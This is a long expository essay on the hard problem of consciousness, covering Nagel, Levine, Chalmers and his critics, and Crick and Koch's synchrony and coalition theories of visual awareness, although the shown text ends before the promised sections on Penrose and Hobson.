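# The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Theories of Francis Crick, Roger Penrose and Allan Hobson

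## The hard problem and what a solution would have to do

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain are accompanied by experience. When someone reaches for a red apple, their brain registers the light from it, sorts that light by wavelength and directs the hand, and the person also sees red. Physiologists can already explain much of the sorting and the reaching. Explaining why the person sees anything during these processes is a different problem. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it is a real problem, whether science can solve it and what a solution would look like.

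Three scientists built research programmes around consciousness in the late twentieth century. Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson in 1953, turned to the brain later in life and searched with the neuroscientist Christof Koch for the neurons whose activity accompanies awareness. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize for work on black holes, argued that human understanding is not computation. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that moments of experience are quantum events in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes inside cells. Allan Hobson, a psychiatrist and sleep researcher at Harvard, described waking, sleep and dreaming as states controlled by the chemistry of the brainstem. Whether any of this work bears on the hard problem depends on what the problem is, which philosophers took about twenty years to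 define precisely.

### What it is like

Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, gave the definition of experience that most later writers use. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be that creature. There is something it is like to have a toothache, for example, but presumably not to be a brick.

Nagel chose bats because few people doubt that mammals have experiences, and because most bats find their way by sonar, a sense that humans lack. A zoologist can learn how a bat's brain compares its shrieks with the returning echoes to work out the distance, size and texture of a moth, but this knowledge does not include what the echo is like for the bat. Imagining having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic does not help either, since this shows at most what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does.

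Nagel traced the difficulty to the way science usually makes progress. Scientists get nearer to the nature of a thing by leaving the human viewpoint behind. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. But what needs explaining about experience is what it is like for the subject, so leaving the subject's viewpoint behind seems to lead away from the topic. Nagel thought that nobody yet understood physicalism, the view that everything is physical, because nobody had any idea how it could be true of the mind, but he did not conclude that it was false.

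Joseph Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, sharpened the difficulty and named it the explanatory gap. He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. People knew heat by what it does, such as expanding the mercury in a thermometer. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do these things, which leaves nothing about heat unexplained. C-fibres explain part of pain in the same way. A sharp object excites nerve endings in the skin, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres make the creature pull away, which explains how pain warns of damage. But pain also hurts, and nothing about a firing C-fibre makes it fit that feeling better than some other feeling, so the way pain feels remains a brute fact.

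Levine drew out an awkward consequence by imagining aliens who behave just as humans in pain do but have hydraulic nervous systems, with "D-valves" in place of C-fibres. The aliens feel no pain if pain is the firing of C-fibres, but they do if pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. No evidence could show which hypothesis is true, because nobody knows what it is about C-fibres that makes their firing hurt. Someone who knew that would also know which physical similarities matter.

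The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued in the early 1970s that pain and C-fibres cannot be identical, since pain without C-fibres seems possible. Levine kept the intuition but concluded only that materialists may be right and still have no explanation of how pain feels. In his later work, according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he is more doubtful that physicalism can ever provide one.

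### Easy problems and the hard one

The phrase "hard problem" comes from David Chalmers, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Chalmers thought that researchers talked past each other because they used one word for several things, and he began by separating out the problems he called easy. There are seven on his list:

- how an organism tells stimuli apart, sorts them and reacts to them;
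- how a cognitive system integrates information;
- how people are able to report their mental states;
- how a system gets access to its own internal states;
- how attention comes to focus on one thing;
- how behaviour comes under deliberate control;
- how wakefulness differs from sleep.

Chalmers called these problems "easy" because researchers know what kind of thing would solve them, namely a neural or computational mechanism, though he expected the details to take a century or two. One of them is the difference between wakefulness and sleep, which Hobson spent his career studying. An account of the physiology that makes a sleeping animal behave differently from a waking one would solve this problem.

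Experience is not on the list, and Chalmers's argument for keeping it off has four steps.

1. To explain a function, it is enough to specify a mechanism that performs it.
2. A physical theory describes structure and dynamics: how parts fit together and how the arrangement changes over time. From structure and dynamics, only more structure and dynamics follow.
3. Experience is not defined by any function.
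4. So when every function has its mechanism, a further question remains open: why does experience go along with all this?

A gene is, by definition, whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, so biologists explained the gene when they showed how DNA does this. Someone who accepted their whole account but still asked why DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word. The same is true of life, where what needs explaining is how living things reproduce, adapt and metabolise. But someone who accepted a complete account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports could still ask why any of it feels like something without misunderstanding the word "experience", though they may be wrong to expect an answer.

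The claim about structure and dynamics is the more ambitious one because it covers discoveries that nobody has made yet. Chalmers holds that any new finding about neurons, however surprising, will be another finding about what neurons do, and that researchers will not find "a phenomenal glow inside a neuron". The claim that experience has no functional definition is more open to objection, and most of his opponents dispute it. He allows that experience may turn out to have a function, and denies only that explaining the function would automatically explain the experience.

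A thought experiment makes the same point. It describes a world that matches this one particle for particle but in which nobody experiences anything. Its inhabitants, whom philosophers call zombies, still wince when they burn themselves and write books about consciousness. Chalmers finds no contradiction in this description. By contrast, a physical duplicate of this world without genes makes no sense, because anyone who copies the molecules has copied the genes. If the physical facts do not guarantee the facts about experience in the same way, then a physical theory alone cannot explain experience. Chalmers does not think that zombies could exist under the actual laws of nature, only that the laws of physics are not what rules them out. The inference from "conceivable" to "possible" is controversial, and many philosophers who can imagine zombies reject it.

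### Denying that there is a separate problem

The most radical reply is that the functions are all there is to explain. Daniel Dennett defended this view for decades, and Chalmers addressed it in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), his answer to 26 commentaries on the original paper. In his best-known argument, Dennett imagined a vitalist, a believer in a special life force, who learns all of modern biology and still insists that there is a "hard problem" of life. The philosopher Patricia Churchland made a similar comparison with heat, and Paul Churchland made one with light. In each case, asking for a further explanation now looks silly, and perhaps the same will be true of experience.

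Chalmers replied that there was never a hard problem of life, even for vitalists. They doubted that matter alone could do things like reproduce and organise itself, and the doubt went away when biochemists showed that it could. The life force was a hypothesis to explain those abilities, so biologists could drop it once they had a better one. Experience can't be dropped in this way because it is one of the things a theory has to explain. Physical explanations of heat and light do leave out what warmth feels like and what it is like to see. Physicists could reasonably leave those experiences for a later theory of consciousness, but a theory of consciousness has to explain them itself.

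This reply defeats the analogy but does not fully answer Dennett. It assumes that there is experience to explain apart from abilities and reactions, which Dennett denied. Chalmers reports that when Dennett examined his own mind, he found only such things as his ability to be moved to tears. Chalmers conceded some justice in the charge that he too had no argument for his starting point. But he placed the burden of proof on Dennett, because nearly everyone thinks there is something more, including most people Chalmers had informally polled at Tufts, Dennett's own university. That is a fair reason to ask Dennett for a strong argument, but it does not show that no such argument exists.

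Patricia Churchland's main complaint was that she doubted anyone could draw a principled line between easy and hard problems, since attention is also felt and neuroscientists are also largely ignorant of how the brain joins sensation to movement. Chalmers answered that his argument does not depend on ignorance. Nobody knows in detail how the brain guides a hand to a cup, but describing the mechanism would fully explain it.

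Keith Frankish has since turned the denial into a positive programme called illusionism. Illusionists hold that introspection misrepresents brain states as having an inner felt quality that they lack, and that science should explain why. Critics object that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. Illusionists think that reaction also needs explaining, and Chalmers has a related interest. In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, he asks why people are disposed to judge that there is a hard problem at all, which he calls the meta-problem. Because the meta-problem concerns judgments, it seems to be a question about functions, and progress on it is possible whether or not illusionists are right.

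Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, argue that there seems to be a hard problem because no theory of consciousness is widely accepted yet. Scientists get from atoms to animals through many intermediate steps, each justified by a theory. The steps from neurons to experience will probably run through psychology, perhaps through mental states that are not themselves conscious. If the link had to be obvious to intuition alone, there would be hard problems everywhere, since without chemistry nobody could see how water could be H2O.

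Rosenthal and Weisberg are right about intuition, but Chalmers's claim does not depend on untutored intuition. He holds that someone who knew all the physical facts and understood what "water" means could work out that water is H2O, whereas the corresponding facts about the brain would leave questions about experience open. It is hard to judge whether he is right before anyone has a theory that supplies those facts, so Rosenthal and Weisberg's patience seems reasonable on that point.

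### Identity, new laws and the limits of the mind

Other materialists accept that the painfulness of pain is real and conceptually distinct from its function, but hold that it is still physical. Two of Chalmers's commentators, Tom Clark and Valerie Hardcastle, defended this view, arguing that if an experience and a brain process always occur together, the best hypothesis is that they are the same thing. The philosopher David Papineau adds that an identity needs no explanation, just as nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens.

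A serious reason to want the identity to hold is that it would let feelings cause actions. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau traces modern physicalism to the causal closure of the physical, the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes. Earlier scientists were open to mental forces that move matter, but by the middle of the twentieth century, detailed knowledge of the electrochemistry of neurons had convinced most scientists that there are none. So if a feeling of thirst is to move a hand toward a glass, it has to be a physical event.

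Chalmers objects that identities elsewhere in science have to be justified. Biologists identified genes with DNA by showing that DNA does what genes do, not just by finding a correlation between them. The identity of pain with a brain process can't be derived from anything else, so it works like a basic law of nature. Levine had noticed that such a law would be odd, because the brute facts of physics, such as the strength of gravity, hold at the most basic level, while this one would appear only in large, highly organised systems. An identity theorist can accept the brute fact and remain a materialist, but these objections weaken the claim to have explained experience.

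Chalmers proposes to treat experience as basic, as Maxwell and others treated electric charge in the nineteenth century after physicists failed to explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms. He would then look for "psychophysical" laws that connect experience with physical processes. He calls this position naturalistic dualism. One of his candidate principles is that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon. Another, which he admits is very speculative, is that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect, in which case even a thermostat might have some minimal experience.

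A theory of this kind does not explain why there is experience at all, just as no theory of matter explains why there is matter. Two other problems are more serious. Chalmers accepts that physics is causally closed, which makes it hard to see what effect experience could have, and he concedes that no experiment open to everyone could conclusively test his laws. The position still has defenders, and *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) sets out the case for treating experience as fundamental, again citing electromagnetism as the precedent.

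Colin McGinn has argued that consciousness may well have a natural explanation that human beings will never grasp, because their minds are "cognitively closed" to it, much as a dog's mind is closed to algebra. Nagel had already allowed for facts beyond human concepts, though he also thought that a new kind of theory might come in the distant future. Chalmers calls McGinn's pessimism premature. It is also hard to test, because people cannot easily distinguish a problem they are unable to solve from one they have not solved yet.

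### What philosophers think

The best figures on how opinion divides over the hard problem come from an online survey of English-publishing philosophers in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 1,785 of the 7,685 people invited (23%) completed it. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that, of the 998 who answered the question about the hard problem, 62.4% accepted or leaned toward the view that there is one, and 29.8% toward the view that there is not. Most of the 998 had volunteered to answer more than their assigned questions, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in the topic.

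A philosopher can accept both physicalism and the hard problem. In the same survey, 51.9% favoured physicalism about the mind and 32.1% opposed it. Unless different sorts of people answered the two questions, at least one philosopher in seven accepts both. The survey also found that 36.5% thought zombies conceivable but not possible, which is the natural position for an identity theorist, while 24.4% thought them possible and only 16.4% found them inconceivable.

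Outside philosophy, the intuition is less uniform than Chalmers's polling might suggest. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), members of the public answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally treated digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness. Philosophers still argue over how to word the problem. At the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference, AAP (2026), one speaker examined the worry that asking how brains "give rise to" experience assumes the two are separate. Chalmers had answered an earlier version of this complaint by saying that one can instead ask why certain physical systems are conscious, and that this question is no easier.

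### Five strategies and an extra ingredient

The most useful part of Chalmers's 1995 paper for judging a scientific theory of consciousness is its classification of what such theories do. Chalmers had noticed that authors often open with the mystery of subjective feeling, present a theory of verbal report or of access to information, and then declare that consciousness is tractable after all. He distinguished five strategies to make this change of subject visible.

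Some researchers explain something other than experience, and the candid ones admit it. Others, such as Dennett, deny the phenomenon. A third group claims to explain experience in full. The sentence to look for in their work is the one that first mentions feeling. It tends to be brief and to follow a long account of information processing, and Chalmers compares the effect to magic.

A more promising strategy is to explain the structure of experience. The colours people see vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and intensity), plausibly because the visual system analyses light along three axes. But this explanation assumes that there are colour experiences, and it would apply equally well to someone who saw red wherever other people see green, as long as all the relations between the colours stayed the same.

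The remaining strategy is to isolate the substrate of experience, meaning the brain processes it depends on. Chalmers puts Crick and Koch's work in this category. He considers it reasonable but incomplete, since a full theory must also explain why those processes, and not others, come with experience.

Chalmers asked theorists who want to go further, "What is your extra ingredient, and why should that account for conscious experience?" In 1995 some people proposed chaotic dynamics and some put their hopes in future neurophysiology, while Penrose favoured processes that no algorithm can reproduce and Hameroff looked to quantum mechanics. Naming an ingredient is the easier part. A theorist must also show that experience follows from it, as genes follow from the facts about DNA. Chalmers's own ingredient, a set of basic laws that tie experience to physical processes, does not meet that standard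 either, because he answers the "why" by declaring the link fundamental.

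## Crick and Koch's first theory: awareness through synchronised firing

Crick and Koch searched for the substrate of experience and postponed the question of why experience accompanies it. Crick stated the general claim behind this search in his 1994 book *The Astonishing Hypothesis*: a person's joys, sorrows, memories, ambitions and sense of free will are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells" and their molecules. He wrote that Lewis Carroll's Alice might have said, "You're nothing but a pack of neurons." His editor doubted that this would astonish anyone. The science journalist John Horgan, who had interviewed Crick in 1991, recalls in *Francis Crick's Depressing Hypothesis* (2024) that he agreed with the editor and considered the claim old-fashioned materialism.

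The philosopher John Searle (1995) defended the title in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, pointing out that Crick's claim was more specific than that the mind depends on the brain. Crick held that neurons produce the mind by raising and lowering their rates of firing, a mechanism that Searle said nobody designing a machine to produce consciousness would have thought of. Other scientists dispute this claim. Penrose thinks that neurons are too big to be the basic unit and looks for something much smaller, while the biologist Gerald Edelman thought they were too small and worked with groups of them.

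The words "no more than" are less clear. An explanation can show that something only appears to happen, as the earth's rotation shows that the sun does not really go down. It can also explain something real, as the behaviour of molecules explains why a table is solid. Searle found that Crick talked as if experience were like the sunset, but in his actual account treated it like solidity, as a real feature that neurons produce. If Crick meant the latter, the hard problem remains, because he still had to explain how neurons produce experience.

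### Why neurons, and why vision

Crick and Koch set out the research programme in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), four years before the book. They complained that most neuroscientists and cognitive scientists did not mention consciousness, partly because behaviourism had made the subject disreputable and partly because nobody saw a useful way to approach it.

Crick and Koch argued for studying neurons rather than treating the brain as a black box. A psychologist who varies what goes into a complicated system and records what comes out can always think of several internal mechanisms that would give the same results, so such experiments can suggest answers but cannot single out one. Crick made the same point to Horgan with an example from his own career. Geneticists knew a good deal about what genes did, but they had to find the molecules to pin down how heredity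 worked. This is a good argument for studying the brain's internal workings, though it does not show at what scale to study them. Penrose and Hameroff would later use similar reasoning to look inside the neuron. Crick and Koch saw no need for that, and remarked in passing that the unity of perception should not require "fancy quantum effects".

Crick and Koch started from two assumptions. The first was that at any moment some active processes in the brain go with consciousness and others do not, and that there must be some difference between them. The second, which they called tentative, was that all forms of consciousness, from pain to sight, use one basic mechanism or a few. If so, understanding one form would largely explain the others. They thought consciousness might be easier to explain than some simpler abilities, such as judging an object's shape from its shading. Engineers can think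 of many ways to get shape from shading, they reasoned, but consciousness is so odd that only a rather special explanation is likely to work.

The second assumption allowed them to study whichever form of consciousness was most convenient, and they chose vision. Monkeys see much as people do, though they lack human language, and physiologists had already studied the visual system in detail. The choice committed Crick and Koch to the view that higher mammals are conscious and that consciousness does not need language.

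### What they set aside

Crick and Koch refused to define consciousness because everyone has a rough idea of what the word means and a premature definition could mislead. As a precedent, Koch noted in *When Looking Is Not Seeing*, an article based on a 1992 lecture, that people had once talked endlessly about how to define a gene while Crick and Watson worked on DNA. Crick and Koch also postponed questions about self-consciousness, the will, the function of consciousness, and whether octopuses and flies are conscious.

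Crick and Koch also set dreaming aside. They thought that a limited form of consciousness often occurs in REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and a waking-like brain rhythm, but for the time being they saw no experimental advantage in studying it. Hobson built his career on the opposite judgement. Crick and Koch also rejected the brainstem as a place to look for consciousness, though it keeps the cortex active and Hobson placed it at the centre of his theories. They wrote that looking there is a little like thinking that the characteristic part of a television set is its electrical supply.

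Their most contentious omission was qualia, the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Koch described lying in bed with a toothache and wondering why activity in one brain cell should feel awful, when activity in a cell two inches away would feel pleasant and activity in another would be the smell of a rose. He concluded that such questions belonged to philosophy and might never have a testable answer. In their 1990 paper, Crick and Koch were slightly more hopeful about a narrower question, whether one person's red is the same as another's. They suggested that scientists might be able to make it plausible that it is, once they know exactly which neural activity accompanies seeing red.

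Searle objected that this misstates the problem, because the difficulty of comparing one person's red with another's is only a small part of it. He found it just as puzzling how the firing of neurons could cause any feeling in one's own case, where no comparison is involved. He added that qualia cannot be set aside while work continues on the rest of consciousness, because without them there is no consciousness.

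Searle's point goes too far as an objection to the experiments, because a physiologist can learn something by comparing the brain activity that goes with seeing a thing to the activity that goes with missing it, without knowing why seeing feels like anything. But his point does count against the end of the 1990 paper, where Crick and Koch ask why consciousness seems so mysterious. They answer that it handles a great deal of information at once, switches quickly from one object to another and relies on very brief memories, and that no familiar machine does all this. They suggest that much of the mystery may disappear once people can build such machines and understand them in detail. Chalmers would count explaining these functions among the easy problems, so Crick and Koch have shifted from the problem they had postponed to one they hoped to solve.

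### How the mechanism was supposed to work

Signals from the eye pass through a relay station in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. Neurons there respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle in one tiny part of the scene. Other areas then process different aspects of the scene. By 1990, anatomists had counted perhaps two dozen visual areas in the macaque monkey. Among these, neurons in area MT respond mostly to motion and depth, those in V4 to colour and shape, and those in 7a to position relative to the head or body.

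Nobody had found a single area of the brain that combines an object's shape, colour, place and movement, and Crick and Koch did not expect there to be one. Nor can there be a separate neuron for every object a person might see, since these features can combine in far too many ways. Seeing one object therefore involves neurons scattered over the cortex, and the binding problem is to explain what makes them act as a unit for a moment.

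Crick and Koch thought the brain has more than one way to solve the binding problem. Evolution and early development wire in some combinations, as in a neuron that responds to a row of points as a line. Others, such as the letters of the alphabet, become fixed through long practice. Neither method helps with a combination that a person has never met before, where the neurons involved probably have no strong connections with one another. For these, the brain needs a quick, temporary form of binding, which is the subject of the theory.

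The theory begins with attention. Crick and Koch supposed that the brain keeps a map of how conspicuous each place in a scene is, and that these places compete for attention. Attention goes to the most conspicuous place, then moves on, perhaps every 60 milliseconds, which is faster than the eyes can move. Koch illustrated this with a test devised by the psychologist Anne Treisman. People find one green letter among red ones at a glance, however many red ones there are. But when they have to find a red O among red Ns and green Os, each added letter lengthens the search by about 30 to 50 milliseconds, probably because they must attend to each letter in turn to check whether it is both red and an O.

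When attention has selected an object, feedback to the cortex, possibly from the thalamus, makes the neurons that represent the object's features fire in step, at between 40 and 70 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz). Neuroscientists call rhythms in roughly this range gamma oscillations. The rhythm marks which neurons belong together but carries no further information about the object. It also makes these neurons more effective, because signals that reach a neuron at the same moment affect it more than the same number of signals spread over time.

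The synchronised firing then activates working memory, which can hold a telephone number for a few seconds, and the person becomes aware of the object. Crick and Koch liked the idea that the rhythm itself activates this memory, but admitted that it had "no experimental support". This was a large gap in the theory, since activating working memory is supposed to make the person conscious of the bound object.

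Suppose a red ball rolls past a stationary green ball. Neurons for red and for green both fire in V4, and neurons for motion fire in MT. The timing of their firing can indicate which colour goes with the motion. Firing rates alone do not, and position may not either, because neurons in these higher areas respond to large parts of the scene. At 40 Hz, one cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. If the neurons for red and for motion fire together at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and the neurons for green fire at about 12, 37 and 62, then a neuron that receives all these signals gets those for red and motion together and those for green at a different time. The two groups have the same rhythm but differ in phase, the point they have reached in the cycle.

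Christoph von der Malsburg had already proposed this use of timing, and Crick and Koch added attention, memory and the link with awareness. According to Koch, neurons for things outside awareness may fire as often as neurons for things within it, but at irregular moments. When someone attends to the red ball, the neurons for it therefore fire in step, while those for the green ball fire out of step until attention shifts to it. Phase differences would matter most when a person is aware of both balls at once. Crick and Koch suspected that the brain can keep only a few distinct rhythms going together, which would explain why people can attend to so little at a time.

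Binding sometimes fails, which is some evidence that the brain has to do it. Koch's example is a witness who glimpses a crime and remembers a man with glasses and a raincoat, when two different men wore them.

An obvious objection is that people seem to see a whole scene, not one clear object in vague surroundings. Crick and Koch answered by proposing a second, faster form of awareness. They linked this "fleeting awareness" to iconic memory, which stores a great deal of visual information but fades in about half a second or less. It would contain only simple or well-learned features, so it would need no temporary binding, and attention would select items from it for fuller processing. They presented this idea very tentatively and warned that anything so brief might be hard to study. The experiments that followed were more informative about the slower form.

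### The cats

The theory drew on recordings that two German groups had just made from the visual cortex of cats. In 1988 Reinhard Eckhorn and his colleagues put arrays of 7 or 19 fine electrodes, spaced about a quarter to a third of a millimetre apart, into the first two visual areas. They found oscillations between 35 and 85 Hz when they showed the cats stimuli that suited the neurons under the electrodes. The oscillations at separate places were synchronised if the neurons there responded to at least one feature in common, such as the same orientation. This was true both of neighbouring patches of cortex and of places in different areas.

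Charles Gray and Wolf Singer led the other group. In *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex* (1989), they moved bars of light across the part of the scene to which a neuron responds. The neuron's firing rose and fell about 40 times a second, in time with the combined electrical activity of the cells around it, and the rhythm was strongest when the bar's angle and direction suited those cells. They found no such rhythm between 20 and 70 Hz in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex, so the cortex itself seemed to generate the oscillation.

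The most suggestive result came later that year, when Gray, Singer and two colleagues compared neurons in separate places. Crick and Koch report that two neurons about 7 millimetres apart oscillated at around 50 Hz when a single long bar crossed the patches of the scene to which they responded. Two shorter bars, one for each neuron, produced a much weaker correlation. Koch adds that the synchrony vanished when the two parts moved in different directions. The local stimulus for each neuron was much the same each time, but whether the pieces formed one object changed.

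This is good evidence that synchrony depends on how the parts of a scene belong together, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. The experiments dealt with joining two pieces of the same bar, whereas the hardest form of the binding problem is joining colour to motion when separate brain areas handle them. Koch proposed an experiment that would have tested this. A monkey would look at red and green bars moving left and right, and learn to find the odd one out, such as the only red bar moving left. If the theory was right, neurons in V4 and MT should fire in step as the monkey found that bar. Koch called the test simple in conception but time-consuming in practice.

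There was a second weakness, which concerned the cats themselves.

### Rhythm without awareness

Most of the cats were lightly anaesthetised, and nobody knew how much they were aware of. Crick and Koch replied that alert cats had shown similar oscillations, so the anaesthetic had not created them. Eckhorn later cited recordings of synchronised gamma activity in awake monkeys. These findings show that the rhythm occurs in waking animals, but they do not address the threat to the theory, which is that the rhythm may also occur in animals that are aware of nothing.

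Crick and Koch were looking for a neural correlate of consciousness, which *Neural correlates of consciousness* (Koch, Massimini and colleagues, 2016) defines as the minimum set of neural mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for one specific experience. Activity that is sufficient for an experience never happens without it, so a single clear case of that activity in an unconscious brain rules it out as a correlate.

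The human evidence was ambiguous from the start. A series of clicks produces a few waves at about 40 Hz over the auditory cortex, and some researchers had reported that these waves disappear when an anaesthetic removes consciousness. Koch described anaesthesiologists who used the waves to check that patients were unconscious, and not just paralysed and unable to form memories. But in the same passage he said that the waves persist under light anaesthesia and in ordinary sleep. Neither case is decisive, because sleepers dream and lightly anaesthetised patients may be partly aware. Still, because the waves continue through sleep, they are a poor candidate for what distinguishes awareness from its absence.

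In 1991 Crick told Horgan that the best evidence for the theory came from unconscious cats. He called the theory "a good, brave, first attempt", but added, "I have my doubts that it will turn out to be right." In their *Scientific American* article, first published in 1992 and updated in 2002, Crick and Koch conceded that the fragmentary evidence gave the idea rather little support. They suggested that the oscillations might instead help the brain to separate a figure from its background, or help with attention.

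Later experiments gave some support to that last suggestion. In 2001 Pascal Fries and his colleagues reported that neurons in a monkey's V4 synchronised more strongly in the gamma range when the monkey attended to the stimulus driving them. People usually attend to what they are aware of, so increased gamma activity for a seen object may be a sign of attention rather than awareness.

Researchers also looked for gamma activity in people who had failed to see something. In 2007, one group flashed words and covered them so quickly that participants could report only some of them. Seen and unseen words raised local gamma activity by about the same amount, but only seen words were followed by brief synchrony between distant parts of the brain. Local gamma activity was therefore not sufficient for awareness, though long-distance synchrony might still be.

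Five years later Jaan Aru and colleagues, including Singer, separated what people see from how clear the picture is. They recorded from electrodes implanted in the higher visual cortex of patients with epilepsy. The patients saw more of a degraded picture when the experimenters made it clearer or when they had seen the picture before. Local gamma activity rose only when the picture was clearer. If it reflected awareness, it should have risen in both cases, so it was apparently following the stimulus.

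Crick and Koch (2003) no longer thought that synchronised firing, at 40 Hz or otherwise, was sufficient for awareness, and they described its extent and significance in the cortex as controversial. In their new framework, groups of neurons compete and the winner determines what a person is conscious of. Synchrony might help a group that is still forming to win. The neurons responding to a single bar in an empty field face little competition, so they might not synchronise at all. A group that has already won may also be able to do without synchrony, which they compared to academic life, where "after obtaining tenure, you can relax a little". Their retreat therefore went further than dropping the claim of sufficiency, because on this account synchrony is not necessary for awareness either.

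*Binding and Consciousness* (Revonsuo and Newman, 1999) discusses Crick and Koch's theory alongside proposals by Singer and by Rodolfo Llinás and Denis Paré, which also connected consciousness with synchrony near 40 Hz but explained the rhythm differently. Crick and Koch's version was distinctive in the role it gave to attention, which they took to select one object at a time. Evidence against that role does not count against the other versions, but all the versions have to explain why so much gamma activity occurs without awareness.

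In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published the most demanding recent test, a set of experiments comparing the predictions of two leading theories of consciousness. One of them, integrated information theory, which Koch took up after Crick's death, predicts that areas at the back of the cortex stay synchronised for as long as a person sees an object. The consortium did not find this lasting synchrony. Crick and Koch's 1990 theory could still be consistent with that result, because it requires the rhythm only until working memory takes over. But researchers have not regained the hope that a single frequency would distinguish the conscious brain, and they now treat gamma activity mainly as a sign that a patch of cortex is responding to a stimulus, whether or not the person sees it.

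## Crick and Koch's later theory: competing groups of neurons

After Crick and Koch gave up the idea that synchronised firing is enough for awareness, they needed another account of what sets the conscious neurons apart. In *A framework for consciousness* (2003), they based this account on competition between groups of neurons. They called it a framework because they expected its outline to be right but many of its details to be wrong. The structure of DNA had set the precedent, since it suggested at once how cells copy genes, but nobody could have worked out from it that copying usually starts with a short stretch of RNA, which the cell later replaces with DNA.

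Crick and Koch still thought it fruitless to tackle the hard problem directly. They hoped it would become clearer once someone had found the neural correlates of consciousness and explained them in causal terms.

### Acting without awareness

Many of people's responses to what they see are fast, stereotyped and unconscious. Crick and Koch called the routines behind them "zombie modes". These routines run in ordinary people alongside conscious vision, so they have little to do with the zombies of philosophy. Their *Scientific American* article describes an extreme case, blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex can point fairly accurately at a target while insisting that they see nothing, though they cannot tell a triangle from a square.

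In a zombie mode, signals probably travel mainly in one direction, from the senses towards action. Visual signals in this mode probably follow the dorsal stream, a series of areas leading up into the parietal lobe near the top of the brain. Conscious vision depends more on the ventral stream, which leads into the temporal lobe at the side of the brain and seems to carry signals in both directions. Crick and Koch knew of no case in which damage to the parietal lobe alone had abolished conscious vision.

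They also argued that the brain does not do everything this way because it would need far too many zombie modes, one for each kind of situation. A slower, general-purpose system can cope with unfamiliar situations and allows time for planning. This is a sensible explanation of why an animal would benefit from such a system, but it does not explain why using it should feel like anything.

### How a coalition wins

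Crick and Koch argued that a person can be conscious of a feature only if some neurons represent it explicitly. To test whether a set of neurons explicitly represents a face, they suggested feeding the neurons' activity into a very simple, single-layer artificial network and checking whether the network can detect the face. Cells in the retina would fail this test because their information about the face still needs a great deal of processing, while cells in the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the ventral stream, would pass.

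Crick and Koch used the term "essential node" for the neurons that represent a feature explicitly, because a person who loses them stops being conscious of that feature. Brain damage can leave a patient unable to see colour, see motion or recognise faces, with most other aspects of experience intact. But a node cannot produce consciousness on its own. If its neurons fired normally but their outgoing connections did not work, the firing would have little effect on the rest of the brain.

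Consciousness requires a coalition, a set of nodes that keep one another active. Suppose a friend in a red coat waves from a crowd. Signals from the eyes first travel quickly and unconsciously up the visual hierarchy, perhaps as far as the front of the brain. Other signals then travel back down, so the observer becomes conscious of the gist of the scene before the details. Neurons for the friend's face, the red coat and the moving arm support one another, while rival coalitions represent other people in the crowd. The winning coalition lasts for a while and determines what the observer sees.

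Attention biases the competition between coalitions of neurons, whether something conspicuous draws it or the observer is looking for something. Crick and Koch compared the process to an election. Unconscious processing corresponds to the primaries, the winning coalition to the party that takes office, and attention to the efforts of journalists and pollsters to make voters care about some issues more than others. Synchronised firing may also help a coalition while it is still forming.

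The new scheme also changed their answer to the binding problem. An object's features belong together because the neurons for them are in one coalition, so the brain does not need a special rhythm to label them. A person can be conscious of several objects at once unless their coalitions rely on the same nodes, in which case attention has to choose between them. This fits the impression of seeing a whole scene better than the 1990 theory did.

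### Snapshots and meaning

The activity at a node must cross a threshold and stay above it for a short time to reach consciousness. Crick and Koch guessed that vision is therefore a series of static snapshots of varying length. A snapshot can include motion because the neurons for a particular movement can signal it by firing at a constant rate, much as a still drawing can suggest that someone is running. This would explain why people are good at telling movements apart but very poor at seeing acceleration, at least when their eyes are not following the object smoothly. If motion is constant within a snapshot, acceleration exists only as a difference between one snapshot and the next. This is weak support for the idea, since the brain might be poor at detecting acceleration for other reasons.

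Crick and Koch also drew on the idea of the homunculus, a little person inside the head who watches what the senses deliver. They suggested picturing the front of the cortex as "looking at" the sensory areas, most of which are at the back. Nearly everyone thinks of themselves as an observer of this kind, and Crick and Koch thought it would be surprising if such a strong illusion did not reflect something about how the brain works. They also thought most activity at the front might be unconscious. If so, people are not directly conscious of their thoughts, only of the images and inner speech that represent them. Whether consciousness depends on the front or the back of the cortex later became one of the main disputes in the field.

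The last part of the framework concerns meaning. An experimenter can discover that certain neurons respond to faces by showing an animal a face, but the animal's brain has to get the meaning of that firing in some other way. Crick and Koch proposed that the meaning comes from the winning coalition's influence on many neurons outside it, which they called the penumbra. When someone sees a hammer, the penumbra includes past associations with hammers, expectations about what will happen next and possible plans for hammering. None of this is conscious unless the coalition shifts to include it.

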